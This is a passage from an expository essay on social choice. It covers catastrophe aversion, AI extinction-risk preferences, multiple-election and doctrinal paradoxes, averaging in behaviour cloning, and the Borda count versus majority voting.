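| Each person has an independent 1% risk | 10 | 0.004% | 110 |
| A 1% chance that everyone dies | 10 | 99% | 10,000 |

The expected square of the number of deaths is the variance plus the square of the average. For the independent risks, this is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 10² = 109.9. For the shared risk, it is 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000. A planner who penalises squared deaths therefore treats the shared risk as about 90 times as bad, although each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

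Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) shows that this can conflict with sharing risks equally. Suppose one person has a 20 per cent risk of death and another has none. If each instead has an independent risk of 10 per cent, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2. But the chance of exactly one death falls from 20 to 18 per cent, while the chance of two rises from 0 to 1 per cent and the chance of none rises from 80 to 81 per cent. So a planner who cares only about how many people die and prefers the equal risks must prefer the wider spread. Keeney proved that anyone with this preference for equality must be risk prone about numbers of deaths, which is the opposite of catastrophe averse.

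His proof assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the analysis to risks that depend on each other. In the example, we could draw lots so that each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying but they never die together. The chance of one death would still be 20 per cent. A planner who can arrange the risks this way doesn't have to choose between equality and avoiding catastrophe.

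It is uncertain whether people dislike catastrophes in this sense. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* reports that most respondents made the catastrophe-averse choice, preferring the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people to an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. But of the 19 sets of survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show the opposite preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

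People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 78 per cent of participants chose a one-third chance that nobody would die over 400 certain deaths. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain. All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of what people would choose when a disaster could destroy a whole society.

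People can also have good reasons for accepting a shared risk. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one dies and the other three lose a relative. If they all fly together, each still has a one in four chance of dying, but none of them will be left to grieve for the others.

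### Judging by final outcomes

Fleurbaey's argument for judging by final outcomes, as an all-knowing judge would, applies most directly to the independent risks. Suppose all 1,000 people accept a 1 per cent risk of death in return for some benefit. We can predict that about ten will die, and those ten would refuse if they knew. Everyone approves in advance only because nobody knows who will die. Fleurbaey would therefore let the planner give extra weight to the people who end up worst off, even if that overrides a unanimous preference.

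With the shared risk, either everyone gains or everyone dies. If we score each final outcome by a power mean with p = 1/2 and average the scores, the independent risks score about 0.980 and the shared risk scores 0.990. The shared risk scores higher because it never leaves some people dead and others alive. When everyone always has the same fate, the average score equals each person's expected utility, so concern for the worst off gives the planner no reason to override their approval.

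The penalty for squared deaths is also a rule about final outcomes, but it gives the opposite ranking. Under Fleurbaey's argument, a planner can consider how many people die together, but someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has to explain why many deaths at once are worse than the same number apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers one explanation. He gives priority to preventing a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths over preventing 200 certain deaths. His reason, as Rheinberger and Treich report it, is that losing about two thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

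### From personal answers to a collective gamble

A planner who asks people only about their own risks won't learn what they think about a risk of everyone dying together. Suppose everyone's present life has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and a new technology would raise the utility of living to 1.02. Everyone accepts a 1 per cent risk of death to get it, because their expected utility would be 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, which is more than 1. For 1,000 people, the expected sum of utilities rises from 1,000 to 1,009.8. It rises by the same amount if the technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, so a planner who maximises the sum accepts that gamble too.

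If the planner subtracts 0.001 times the expected square of the number of deaths, the independent risks still score about 1,009.7, but the shared risk scores 999.8 and she turns it down. She has no basis in the people's answers for choosing 0.001, since nobody asked them about a shared risk. If they care only about their own survival, turning down the shared risk overrides their unanimous preference.

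They may care about more than that. If each person gives the death of the whole group a utility of −1, because it would also kill their children and end everything they had worked for, the shared gamble is worth 0.99 × 1.02 − 0.01 = 0.9998 to each of them. Everyone would reject it, and so would a planner who maximised the sum of their utilities. In that case, the error came from treating "I die" and "we all die" as the same outcome. Before adding a penalty for catastrophes, the planner should ask people directly about the shared outcome, and the penalty should not count concerns that their answers already include.

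### Combining attitudes to human extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, discuss this problem for advanced AI that might bring rapid economic growth or human extinction. Their model treats the risk of extinction like an individual's risk of death, as economists usually do. They warn, citing their own 2025 work, that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity would accept a risk of extinction, because a population can replace individuals through reproduction.

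For example, suppose the survivors in each generation have enough children to double their number. If 1 per cent of people die before having children, a large population still grows by 98 per cent per generation. If instead each generation has a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying before having children, the expected size of the population is the same, but the chance that anybody is left after 100 generations is about 37 per cent.

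Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight society puts on extinction could be added to the rate at which the model discounts the future, and they try rates between 0.2 and 5 per cent a year. But a higher discount rate also shrinks the value of the distant future that extinction would destroy, so it can make a planner more willing to accept a late extinction in exchange for early growth.

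The result also depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a coefficient θ, which also describes aversion to risk. With θ = 1, the utility of consumption C is its natural logarithm, which has no upper limit, while with θ = 2 it is 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1. Suppose consumption is now 10 times the subsistence level, and a gamble would either raise it to 1,000 times subsistence or kill everyone, leaving a utility of 0. With θ = 1, success would raise utility from 2.3 to 6.9, so the gamble is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 67 per cent. With θ = 2, success would raise utility only from 0.9 to 0.999, so the risk would have to be below 9.9 per cent.

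If half the population has each attitude, we could average their limits and accept risks up to 38 per cent. We could instead average their coefficients, which gives θ = 1.5 and a limit of 29 per cent. If everyone has to agree, the limit is 9.9 per cent. Growiec and Prettner say it is unclear how such differences should be combined. They also question whether the way people spread their spending over time, which θ also describes, reveals anything about how much extinction risk they would accept.

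In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and they think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They call this a dictatorial way of combining preferences. Humanity as a whole could then act as if it were much less averse to risk than the average person, or even as if it liked risk.

Beliefs about extinction from AI differ too. The published estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01 per cent to above 95 per cent, so people could agree to a gamble for very different reasons. Suppose Ann has θ = 2 and puts the risk at 5 per cent, while Ben has θ = 1 and puts it at 60 per cent. Each estimate is below that person's limit, so both approve. The no-betting test would count their agreement, because a shared belief of 5 per cent could justify the gamble for both. But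 if they compared their evidence and settled on the average of their estimates, 32.5 per cent, Ann would oppose the gamble.

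## Combining whole outcomes or separate questions

In the examples so far, people mostly compared whole outcomes. Many groups instead divide a decision into separate questions, settle each one by majority vote or by averaging, and combine the answers. American voters, for instance, may choose a president, a senator and a representative on the same day, and officials count each contest separately. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* that the result can be a combination that no voter chose.

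### A winning combination without a supporter

In their example, 13 voters choose a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative, in that order. They cast the following ballots:

| DDD | DDR | DRD | RDD | DRR | RDR | RRD | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The Republican wins the presidency by 7 votes to 6, and Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. The result is RDD, the only combination that no voter chose.

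To explain this, Brams and colleagues separate direct support for a combination, from ballots that match it on all three offices, from partial support, from ballots that match it on two. In each case they subtract the votes for the exact opposite. RDD's direct support, n₀, is 0 − 1 = −1, since one person voted for DRR. The ballots that match RDD on two offices are DDD, RRD and RDR, and each has 3 votes against 1 for its opposite, so n₁, n₂ and n₃ are all 2. A combination wins all three offices exactly when

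n₀ + n₁ + n₂ + n₃ > 2 × (the largest of n₁, n₂ and n₃).

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 4. A combination with the fewest votes can't have more than its opposite, so n₀ is zero or negative. The combination can then win only if its partial support is spread fairly evenly, and it loses if any of n₁, n₂ and n₃ is zero or less.

Brams and colleagues looked for real cases in the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. Nobody voted for the winning side on all 28, which isn't very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. The votes on three environmental bond propositions are more informative, because three questions have only eight combinations. The county's majorities approved two of the bonds and rejected the third. Fewer than 6 per cent of voters voted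 for that combination, while 26 per cent voted for all three bonds and 25 per cent against all three.

A combination that nobody chose can still be a good compromise, as C was for Ann and Ben. RDD agrees with nine of the 13 ballots on two of the three offices. Whether those nine voters should be content with it depends on how much they care about the third office.

### When everyone prefers the opposite

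Suppose three voters want DDR, DRD and RDD on three issues. Each gets a utility of 3 from winning the issue on which they want R, and 1 from winning each of the others.

| Voter's favourite | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Utility of DDD | Utility of RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | D (1) | D (1) | R (3) | 2 | 3 |
| DRD | D (1) | R (3) | D (1) | 2 | 3 |
| RDD | R (3) | D (1) | D (1) | 2 | 3 |

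If the voters decide each issue by majority, D wins every issue by two votes to one, but all three voters prefer RRR to the resulting DDD. If we add utilities instead, R beats D by 3 to 2 on each issue, and the result is RRR.

So dividing the decision doesn't have to do harm. If each person's utility for the whole is the sum of their utilities for the parts, adding utilities issue by issue always finds the combination with the highest total. Majority voting fails here because it counts a strong preference and a weak one as one vote each. The ballots would be the same if every issue were worth 1 to every voter, even though DDD would then give each voter 2 and RRR only 1.

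The common scale has to cover all the issues together. Normalising on each issue separately would bring the problem back, because when an issue has only two answers, adding up normalised preferences is the same as taking a majority vote.

*Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) describes the same pattern in a local election where three voters choose a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief. Each winner gets two thirds of the votes, and each voter has voted for two of the three winners. Yet all three voters would rather have the three losers, because each cares most about the one post where their candidate lost.

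### How general the failure is

A person's preferences are separable if their preferred answer to each question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) prove in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* that, even when everyone's preferences are separable, a rule using only people's yes-or-no answers is guaranteed to avoid combinations that everyone would reject in favour of another if and only if it always selects somebody's favourite combination.

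The proof has two cases. If the result is somebody's favourite, that person prefers no other outcome. If it is nobody's favourite, every voter has lost on at least one question. Each of them might care more about that question than about all the others combined, in which case they would all prefer the outcome with every answer reversed.

Few rules pass this test. Suppose three voters answer YYN, YNY and NYY. Each question gets two yes votes and one no, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all questions alike must give all three questions the same answer. The result is YYY or NNN, and nobody voted for either. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver extend this argument to any number of voters when there are three or more questions, and to any number of questions when the number of voters is even. With two questions and an odd number of voters, majority voting passes because the two majorities must share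 at least one voter.

Giving some voters more weight, or using different rules for different questions, doesn't help. Benoît and Kornhauser prove that with three or more seats, a seat-by-seat rule can avoid ever electing a unanimously rejected assembly only by letting one voter decide everything. The same is true with two seats if at least one of them has three or more candidates.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver left the question of how often this failure occurs for further research. For a rough idea, we can suppose that three voters answer every question by tossing a coin. The table gives the chance that the combination of majority answers matches nobody's ballot, in which case everyone might prefer the opposite combination.

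| Questions | Possible combinations | Chance that nobody voted for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9% |
| 5 | 32 | 38% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 83% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 98% |
| 28 | 268,435,456 | 99.9% |

Real voters' answers are correlated, which makes common combinations more likely, and voters don't always care most about the question they lost. The last column is therefore a poor guide to how often real voters would unanimously reject an outcome, but it shows how quickly the risk can grow as the ballot gets longer.

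In a large electorate with a short ballot, almost every combination is somebody's favourite. Benoît and Kornhauser concede that strict unanimous rejection is then unlikely, but they don't find this very reassuring. If a million people held each of the three sets of preferences in the example above, and one more person wanted DDD, then DDD would no longer be unanimously rejected, but three million people would still prefer RRR.

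The result can be even worse when preferences aren't separable. In an example adapted from Benoît and Kornhauser, four equal groups plan a joint holiday. The first wants to hike in Iceland, the second to visit hot springs in Iceland, the third to sunbathe in Crete and the fourth to sunbathe in Florida. When they vote separately on place and activity, Iceland and sunbathing each get half the votes, and no other option gets more than a quarter. So they go sunbathing in Iceland, which all of them rank last.

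### Equal weights and Ostrogorski's paradox

If every voter considers all the issues equally important, majority voting on each issue maximises the number of issues on which people get their way, summed across voters, so no other combination of decisions can be better for everyone.

Deciding each issue by majority vote can produce an outcome that most voters like less than its opposite. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. Three voters want YNN, NYN and NNY, and the other two want YYY. Yes wins each issue by three votes to two. But the first three voters each lose on two of the three issues, so they would prefer NNN, which would beat YYY by three votes to two. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

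If two parties ran on these platforms and people voted for the one they agreed with more often, the NNN party would win even though a majority disagreed with it on every issue. This is the original form of Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. Baharav and colleagues use the name for any case in which the majority's answers lose a vote to some other combination of answers. They prove that checking for this is computationally hard, so no known method is sure to finish in a reasonable time when there are many issues.

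Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side has at least three quarters of the votes, on average over the issues. A voter who would prefer every decision reversed has lost on more than half the issues. If more than half the voters would prefer this, more than a quarter of all votes must be on losing sides. In the example with five voters, the average majority is only 60 per cent.

### Premises and conclusions

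Sometimes the answer to one question follows logically from the answers to others. Mongin presents a court case devised by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant owes compensation. All three agree that he owes it if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Broken? | Valid? | Compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
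| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This is the doctrinal paradox, also called the discursive dilemma. Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can vote on the premises and award compensation against the opinion of two judges, or vote on the conclusion and deny compensation even though a majority accepts each premise for awarding it.

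Other voting rules don't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that, for connected propositions of this kind, no procedure always gives consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats people alike, and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only the opinions about that proposition.

If the premises are questions of fact, we can ask which vote is more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently of everything else. The table gives the chance that the court reaches the correct verdict.

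| The truth | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and broken | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises awards compensation more often than voting on the conclusion does, both when the defendant owes it and when he doesn't. The choice depends on whether wrongly denying compensation is worse than wrongly awarding it, and on how often defendants owe it.

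With more premises, everyone can reject a conclusion even though a majority accepts each premise. Suppose a plan makes sense only if five conditions hold, and five equal groups each doubt a different one. Each condition gets 80 per cent support, but nobody thinks the plan should go ahead. The test of three quarters doesn't help, because each group agrees with the majority on four of the five conditions and still rejects the conclusion. If the conditions are matters of fact, though, the majorities may be right about all five. The groups' agreement against the plan is then spurious in Mongin's sense, since each group rejects the others' reasons.

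### Averaging positions

Suppose half the passengers in a vehicle want to pass a tree one metre to the left and the other half want to pass it one metre to the right. Averaging their preferred positions would steer the vehicle into the tree, which everyone rejects. Now suppose each passenger has a utility of 10 for their own side, 8 for the other side and 0 for hitting the tree. The average utility is then 9 for either side and 0 for the tree, so choosing the highest average avoids the tree, and a coin toss can decide between the two sides.

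Robots make this mistake when they learn by behaviour cloning, in which an algorithm trains a model to copy recorded actions. The usual training method minimises the squared difference between the model's action and the recorded ones. If half the records are at −1 and half at +1, the average squared difference for an action x is

((x − 1)² + (x + 1)²)/2 = x² + 1,

which is smallest at x = 0.

In an experiment in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle. It learned from 100 demonstrations, half of which went left and half right. With behaviour cloning, it pushed the block straight towards the obstacle. When it instead chose actions using a learned measure of distance to the goal, it went around the obstacle.

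Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, describe a model that works out the possible routes from the shape of the surroundings, explicitly selects one, and only then chooses an action. In simulation it succeeded in over 95 per cent of test cases, including ones unlike its training data. Four other methods that learn from recorded demonstrations succeeded in at most 43 per cent of familiar cases and 20 per cent of new ones. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to averaging.

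Averaging positions works well when everyone's utility falls with the square of the distance from their favourite position, because the average then has the highest total utility. More generally, if everyone's utility curve bends downwards, Jensen's inequality implies that each person likes the average at least as much as a lottery that picks one person's favourite at random. The tree breaks this condition by putting a dip in the middle of the curve.

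Averaging can even do better than voting on each question. Suppose three residents each want to spend £1 million on a different project (a park, a library or a pool) and nothing on the other two. Each prefers budgets closer to their own, measured by straight-line distance. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) study preferences of this kind in *Voting on multiple issues*. With such preferences, majority voting on each amount selects the median. The wishes for each project are 0, 0 and 1, so the town spends nothing, which is a distance of 1 (in millions of pounds) from what each resident wants. Averaging their budgets gives each project a third of a million, at a distance of only 0.82, so all three would prefer it. This would not hold if a partly funded project, such as a third of a swimming pool, were useless.

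Gershkov and colleagues show that changing the questions can improve the result. Suppose the residents first vote on the total, and all of them want £1 million. They then vote on the amount for the pool and on the difference between the amounts for the park and the library. Both medians are zero, so the park and the library get £500,000 each. The sum of the squared distances falls from 3 to 2.5, although the resident who wanted the pool is worse off than when the town spent nothing.

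### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to let people vote on whole combinations. Brams and colleagues suggest approval ballots or a Borda count. In the example of the three voters with unequal weights, if everyone approves each combination worth at least 3 to them, RRR gets three approvals and no other combination gets more than two.

The drawback is that m yes-or-no questions have 2ᵐ combinations, and Brams and colleagues think that ranking more than about eight of them would be a burden. It is easier to ask each voter for a single favourite, since an ordinary ballot already shows it, and the winner can't be a combination that nobody voted for. But the winner may have very little support. In Los Angeles County, the most common ballot, apart from those that abstained on everything, was no on all 28 propositions. Only 1.72 per cent of voters cast it, but counting combinations would have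 defeated every proposition. Pairwise votes between combinations also have a drawback, because they can produce a majority cycle.

A second remedy is to vote on one question at a time and announce each result before the next vote. This would work for the holiday, because once the groups had settled on Iceland, nobody would vote for sunbathing. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) found that voting in sequence prevents the outcome from being a combination that every voter ranks last. When voters look ahead, this is because the last vote is between two complete combinations, so the result must beat at least one other combination.

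In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang assume that voters decide the issues one at a time, know one another's preferences and plan ahead. They show that with ten issues and at least 201 voters, the winner can be worse for every voter than 969 of the other 1,023 combinations. Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help. Voting in sequence also doesn't help the three voters with unequal weights, who still end up with DDD. D will win the last issue by two votes to one whatever happened earlier, so nobody can influence that result by voting differently on the second issue. The same reasoning applies to the first.

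These voters could trade votes instead. If the first two each support R on the other's most important issue, the result is DRR, which gives them 4 each and the third voter nothing. All three could agree on RRR and get 3 each, but any two can do better by making a deal without the third.

The third remedy, adding utilities, has some general support for committees elected with approval ballots. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) credits Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron with a 2020 proof about rules that score whole committees by voters' satisfaction. If the score rises whenever anyone is more satisfied, the rule never elects a unanimously rejected committee. Many well-known rules that fill seats one at a time lack this guarantee.

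When preferences are separable and add up across issues, each voter needs to report only one weight per issue, or 28 numbers for 28 issues. But voters can exaggerate, and somebody has to put their weights on a common scale. Baharav and colleagues mention two schemes that deal with both problems by giving everyone a fixed budget. With storable votes, people can save votes from one decision to use on another. With quadratic voting, each person gets credits, and casting v votes on an issue takes v² credits. If each of the three voters uses 11 credits to cast three votes on their most important issue and one on each of the others, R wins every issue by three votes to two.

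A fixed budget is another normalisation, so it gives everyone the same influence even if some care more about the issues as a whole. The quadratic rule does limit people like Bob, who want only one thing, because spending 11 credits on a single issue would give him only about 3.3 votes. People also have reason to spend more on contests they expect to be close, so their votes partly reflect guesses about other voters.

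Weights for single issues can't represent the objection to sunbathing in Iceland, which concerns a pair of answers. Voters could express it if they also gave a number for every pair of questions. With 28 yes-or-no questions, each voter would have to supply 406 numbers, one for each question and one for each of the 378 pairs. That is far fewer than the 268 million needed to value every combination separately, but still more than most people would be willing to fill in.

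## Combining rankings and deciding which of them cancel

Most ballots ask people only to rank the options or name a favourite. With two options, that is enough information for majority voting, which is hard to fault. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike, lets any single changed vote break a tie, and never counts a vote for an option against it (Miller, 2015, *Complexities of Majority Voting*).

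With three options, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose nine people rank A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, two BCA and three CAB. A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. This is a majority cycle. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would rather have something else. This resembles the election of three officials whom no voter had chosen together. A majority answers yes to each of the questions "A over B?", "B over C?" and "C over A?", but no voter answers yes to all three.

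Arrow's theorem explains why changing the rule doesn't remove every difficulty. With three or more options, no procedure for turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It gives a ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- It ranks X above Y whenever everyone does.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.

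Majority comparison fails the first condition because it can produce a cycle, which isn't a ranking. Most other rules fail the last one, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) shows why people want this condition, using a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had put Rubio last, Kasich would have won without anyone changing their mind about Kasich and Trump.

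### Which ballots cancel

A set of ballots cancels under a voting rule if adding it to other ballots never changes the result. This cancellation is exact, whereas survey errors average out only approximately. Which sets cancel depends on the rule.

The ballots ABC and CBA rank the options in opposite orders. Together they add one vote to each side of every head-to-head comparison, so they cancel under pairwise majority. They also cancel under the Borda count, because each option gets two points in total. They don't cancel under plurality, which counts only first places, because A and C get one vote each and B gets none.

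Cancelling opposite rankings can change which option wins under plurality. In an example from *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability* (Saari, 1986), four voters rank three options CAB, three rank them BAC and two rank them ABC. Plurality puts C first with 4 votes, then B with 3 and A with 2. But in pairwise votes, A beats C by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3. CAB and BAC are opposites, and if we remove three of each, only one CAB and two ABC remain, so A comes first under plurality too. Saari proves that, for any number of options, a plurality ranking can occur with any pattern of pairwise majorities.

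The three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB put each option once in each place. Each option gets one first place and three Borda points, so the rankings cancel under plurality and Borda. They don't cancel under pairwise majority, because two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

| Ballots added | Plurality | Pairwise majority | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, CBA | A and C gain on B | No change | No change |
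| ABC, BCA, CAB | No change | A gains on B, B on C and C on A | No change |

The nine ballots at the start contain two complete trios. Removing them leaves two ABC ballots and one CAB ballot. A then beats B by 3 votes to 0 and C by 2 to 1, so the cycle is gone. A's Borda score falls from 11 to 5, and B's and C's each fall from 8 to 2, so the differences between the scores stay the same.

Adding trios can also replace one majority winner with another. Suppose two people vote ABC and one votes BAC, so A beats both rivals. Six more people then join, two each voting ACB, CBA and BAC, which makes two complete trios of the opposite kind. B now beats both A and C by 5 votes to 4. Under the Borda count, A still wins with 11 points, to 10 for B and 6 for C.

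### Conditions that lead to the Borda count

In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets four conditions. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) states them for full rankings:

- Neutrality: renaming the options changes nothing except the names in the result.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- Consistency: if two separate groups each rank X at least as high as Y, so does the combined group, and it ranks X strictly higher if either group did.
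- Cancellation: if every pair of options ties head to head, all the options tie.

The cancellation condition covers opposite ballots but not the trio, whose head-to-head votes are 2 to 1. The trio cancels because of the other conditions. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three ballots in a different order. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must therefore produce a tie, and by consistency, adding a tied group to other ballots can't change their result. A critic who wants the trio to count has to give up one of these conditions, usually consistency.

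Maskin reports a further theorem of Young's, from 1975, that explains where the points come from. Consistency, together with equal treatment of voters and of options, leads to a rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place. If first, second and third place get a, b and c points, the ballots ABC and CBA together give A and C a + c points each and B 2b points. They cancel only if b is halfway between a and c, which gives the Borda count. With four options, opposite ballots would also cancel with 4, 3, 1 and 0 points, so deriving the Borda count requires the full cancellation condition.

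Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, prove a version in which each person's comparisons may form a cycle, as the results of a sports tournament can. They replace faithfulness with a condition that a higher-ranked option keeps its lead when it gains ground on a third option. An important step in the proof shows that only the head-to-head margins can affect the result. Suppose two sets of ballots have the same margins, but only the first ranks X above Y. Reversing every ballot in the second set reverses its result. If we add the reversed ballots to the first set, consistency puts X above Y. But every head-to-head vote is now a tie, so cancellation requires X and Y to tie, which is a contradiction.

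### Splitting the margins in two

The Borda count and pairwise majority use the same margins, and *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) shows where they differ. Zwicker splits the margins between three options into a cyclic part, which is the same on every edge of the triangle the options form, and a part that comes from the Borda scores. Electrical engineers split the currents in a circuit the same way.

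Let m(A,B) be A's margin over B, which is negative if A loses. The cyclic part is the average of the margins around the triangle:

c = (m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A))/3.

The remainder on each edge is two thirds of the difference between the two options' Borda scores. For the nine ballots at the start, c = (5 + 3 + 1)/3 = 3.

| Comparison | Margin | Cyclic part | Part from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 3 | 2 |
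| B over C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C over A | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The scores put A ahead of C by 2, but the cyclic part puts C ahead of A by 3, so C wins that comparison by 1. Majorities form a cycle whenever the cyclic part outweighs every score difference that opposes it. Removing two trios reduces the cyclic part by 2 on each edge without changing the scores. The cyclic part is then 1, so A beats C by 1. The cyclic part therefore measures what fails to cancel under majority comparison.

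Even a single ballot has a cyclic part. The ballot ABC has margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for C over A. These split into a cyclic part of 1/3 on each margin and a part from scores of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. Zwicker writes that each vote "consists of a cycle hidden by a mask", where the mask is the part from scores. In a group, the masks can largely cancel while the cycles add up, even if nobody's preferences are circular.

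### Whether the trio should count

With three options, the cyclic part is the only reason the Borda count and majority comparison can disagree. Without it, every margin would be two thirds of the difference between the two options' Borda scores, so the two methods would always agree. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, Saari (1999) builds a general theory of such conflicts. He regards the trio as a tie, although head-to-head votes do not produce one.

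Saari mainly argues that separate comparisons discard information about how each person's preferences fit together. In the trio, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 votes to 1. The totals would be the same if two people had circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and the third had the reverse. A method that uses only head-to-head winners can't tell those three from voters with consistent rankings. Saari also found that the Borda count allows the fewest kinds of paradox among rules that give fixed points for each place.

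The ballots also suggest how strongly people feel. In the three ballots ACB, CBA and BAC, two people prefer B to A, but both rank them next to each other. The third prefers A to B and ranks C in between. If each place has the same average utility for every voter, A, B and C have equal expected totals, whatever those averages are, because each option is ranked first once, second once and third once.

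Maskin uses this idea to argue against Arrow's independence condition. Suppose 45 per cent of voters rank three options XZY and 55 per cent rank them YXZ. Per hundred voters, X gets 145 Borda points and Y gets 110. If the first group switches to XYZ, Y gets 155 and beats X, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This violates independence, but the position of Z is evidence about strength of preference. An observer with no prior reason to expect any option to be better liked than another should expect a larger gap between X and Y when a voter ranks Z between them.

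Maskin therefore lets the group's ranking of X and Y depend on which one each voter prefers and how many options that voter places between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets this weaker condition and several milder ones, including equal treatment of voters and of options. The weaker condition still rules out the kind of vote splitting that defeated Kasich.

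One objection is that, in the same example, the Borda count elects X when X's supporters rank Z between X and Y, although 55 per cent of voters rank Y first. Rankings also give only indirect evidence of how strongly voters hold their preferences, and that evidence depends on who chose the options. If X's supporters nominated Z because they knew that only they would rank it above Y, its position is weak evidence of how much anyone cares. They could also get the same benefit by deliberately ranking Y last.

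A defender of majority rule can also deny that the trio is neutral. In the example where six people joined three others, five of the nine prefer B to A, and cancelling six ballots ignores that majority. Symmetry shows that the trio by itself gives no reason to choose A, B or C, but the trio may still be relevant to a choice between A and B once other ballots have ruled out C.

The defender doesn't have to abandon consistency altogether, either. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. It satisfies a version of consistency that applies to whole rankings, and it still elects any option that beats every other option.

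Once utilities are considered, cancelling opposite ballots is harder to justify than cancelling the trio. Ann's ballot (ACB) and Ben's (BCA) cancel under both the Borda count and pairwise majority, but as with the partners choosing a restaurant, the rankings don't show whether C, the middle option for both, is a good compromise. The trio gives all three options the same total utility however much second place is worth, as long as each place is worth the same to everyone.

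### Choosing when majorities run in a circle

Condorcet's solution to a majority cycle among three options, quoted in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), was to drop the narrowest majority, as ranked pairs does. For the nine ballots, this drops C's majority of 1 over A and elects A, as the Borda count does. Kemeny's rule agrees with Condorcet in this case. It remains unclear how Condorcet meant to extend the idea to four or more options.

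The answers can differ in real elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that in the 2022 race for a seat on the Oakland school board in California, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Condorcet's answer is to drop the majority of 46 and elect Hutchinson, who also won the official count by instant runoff. The cyclic part is 902/3, or about 301, slightly more than Hutchinson's lead over Resnick. So the Borda count, which cancels the trios, would elect Resnick by 2.5 points, if we give each candidate half a point when a ballot doesn't rank one above the other.

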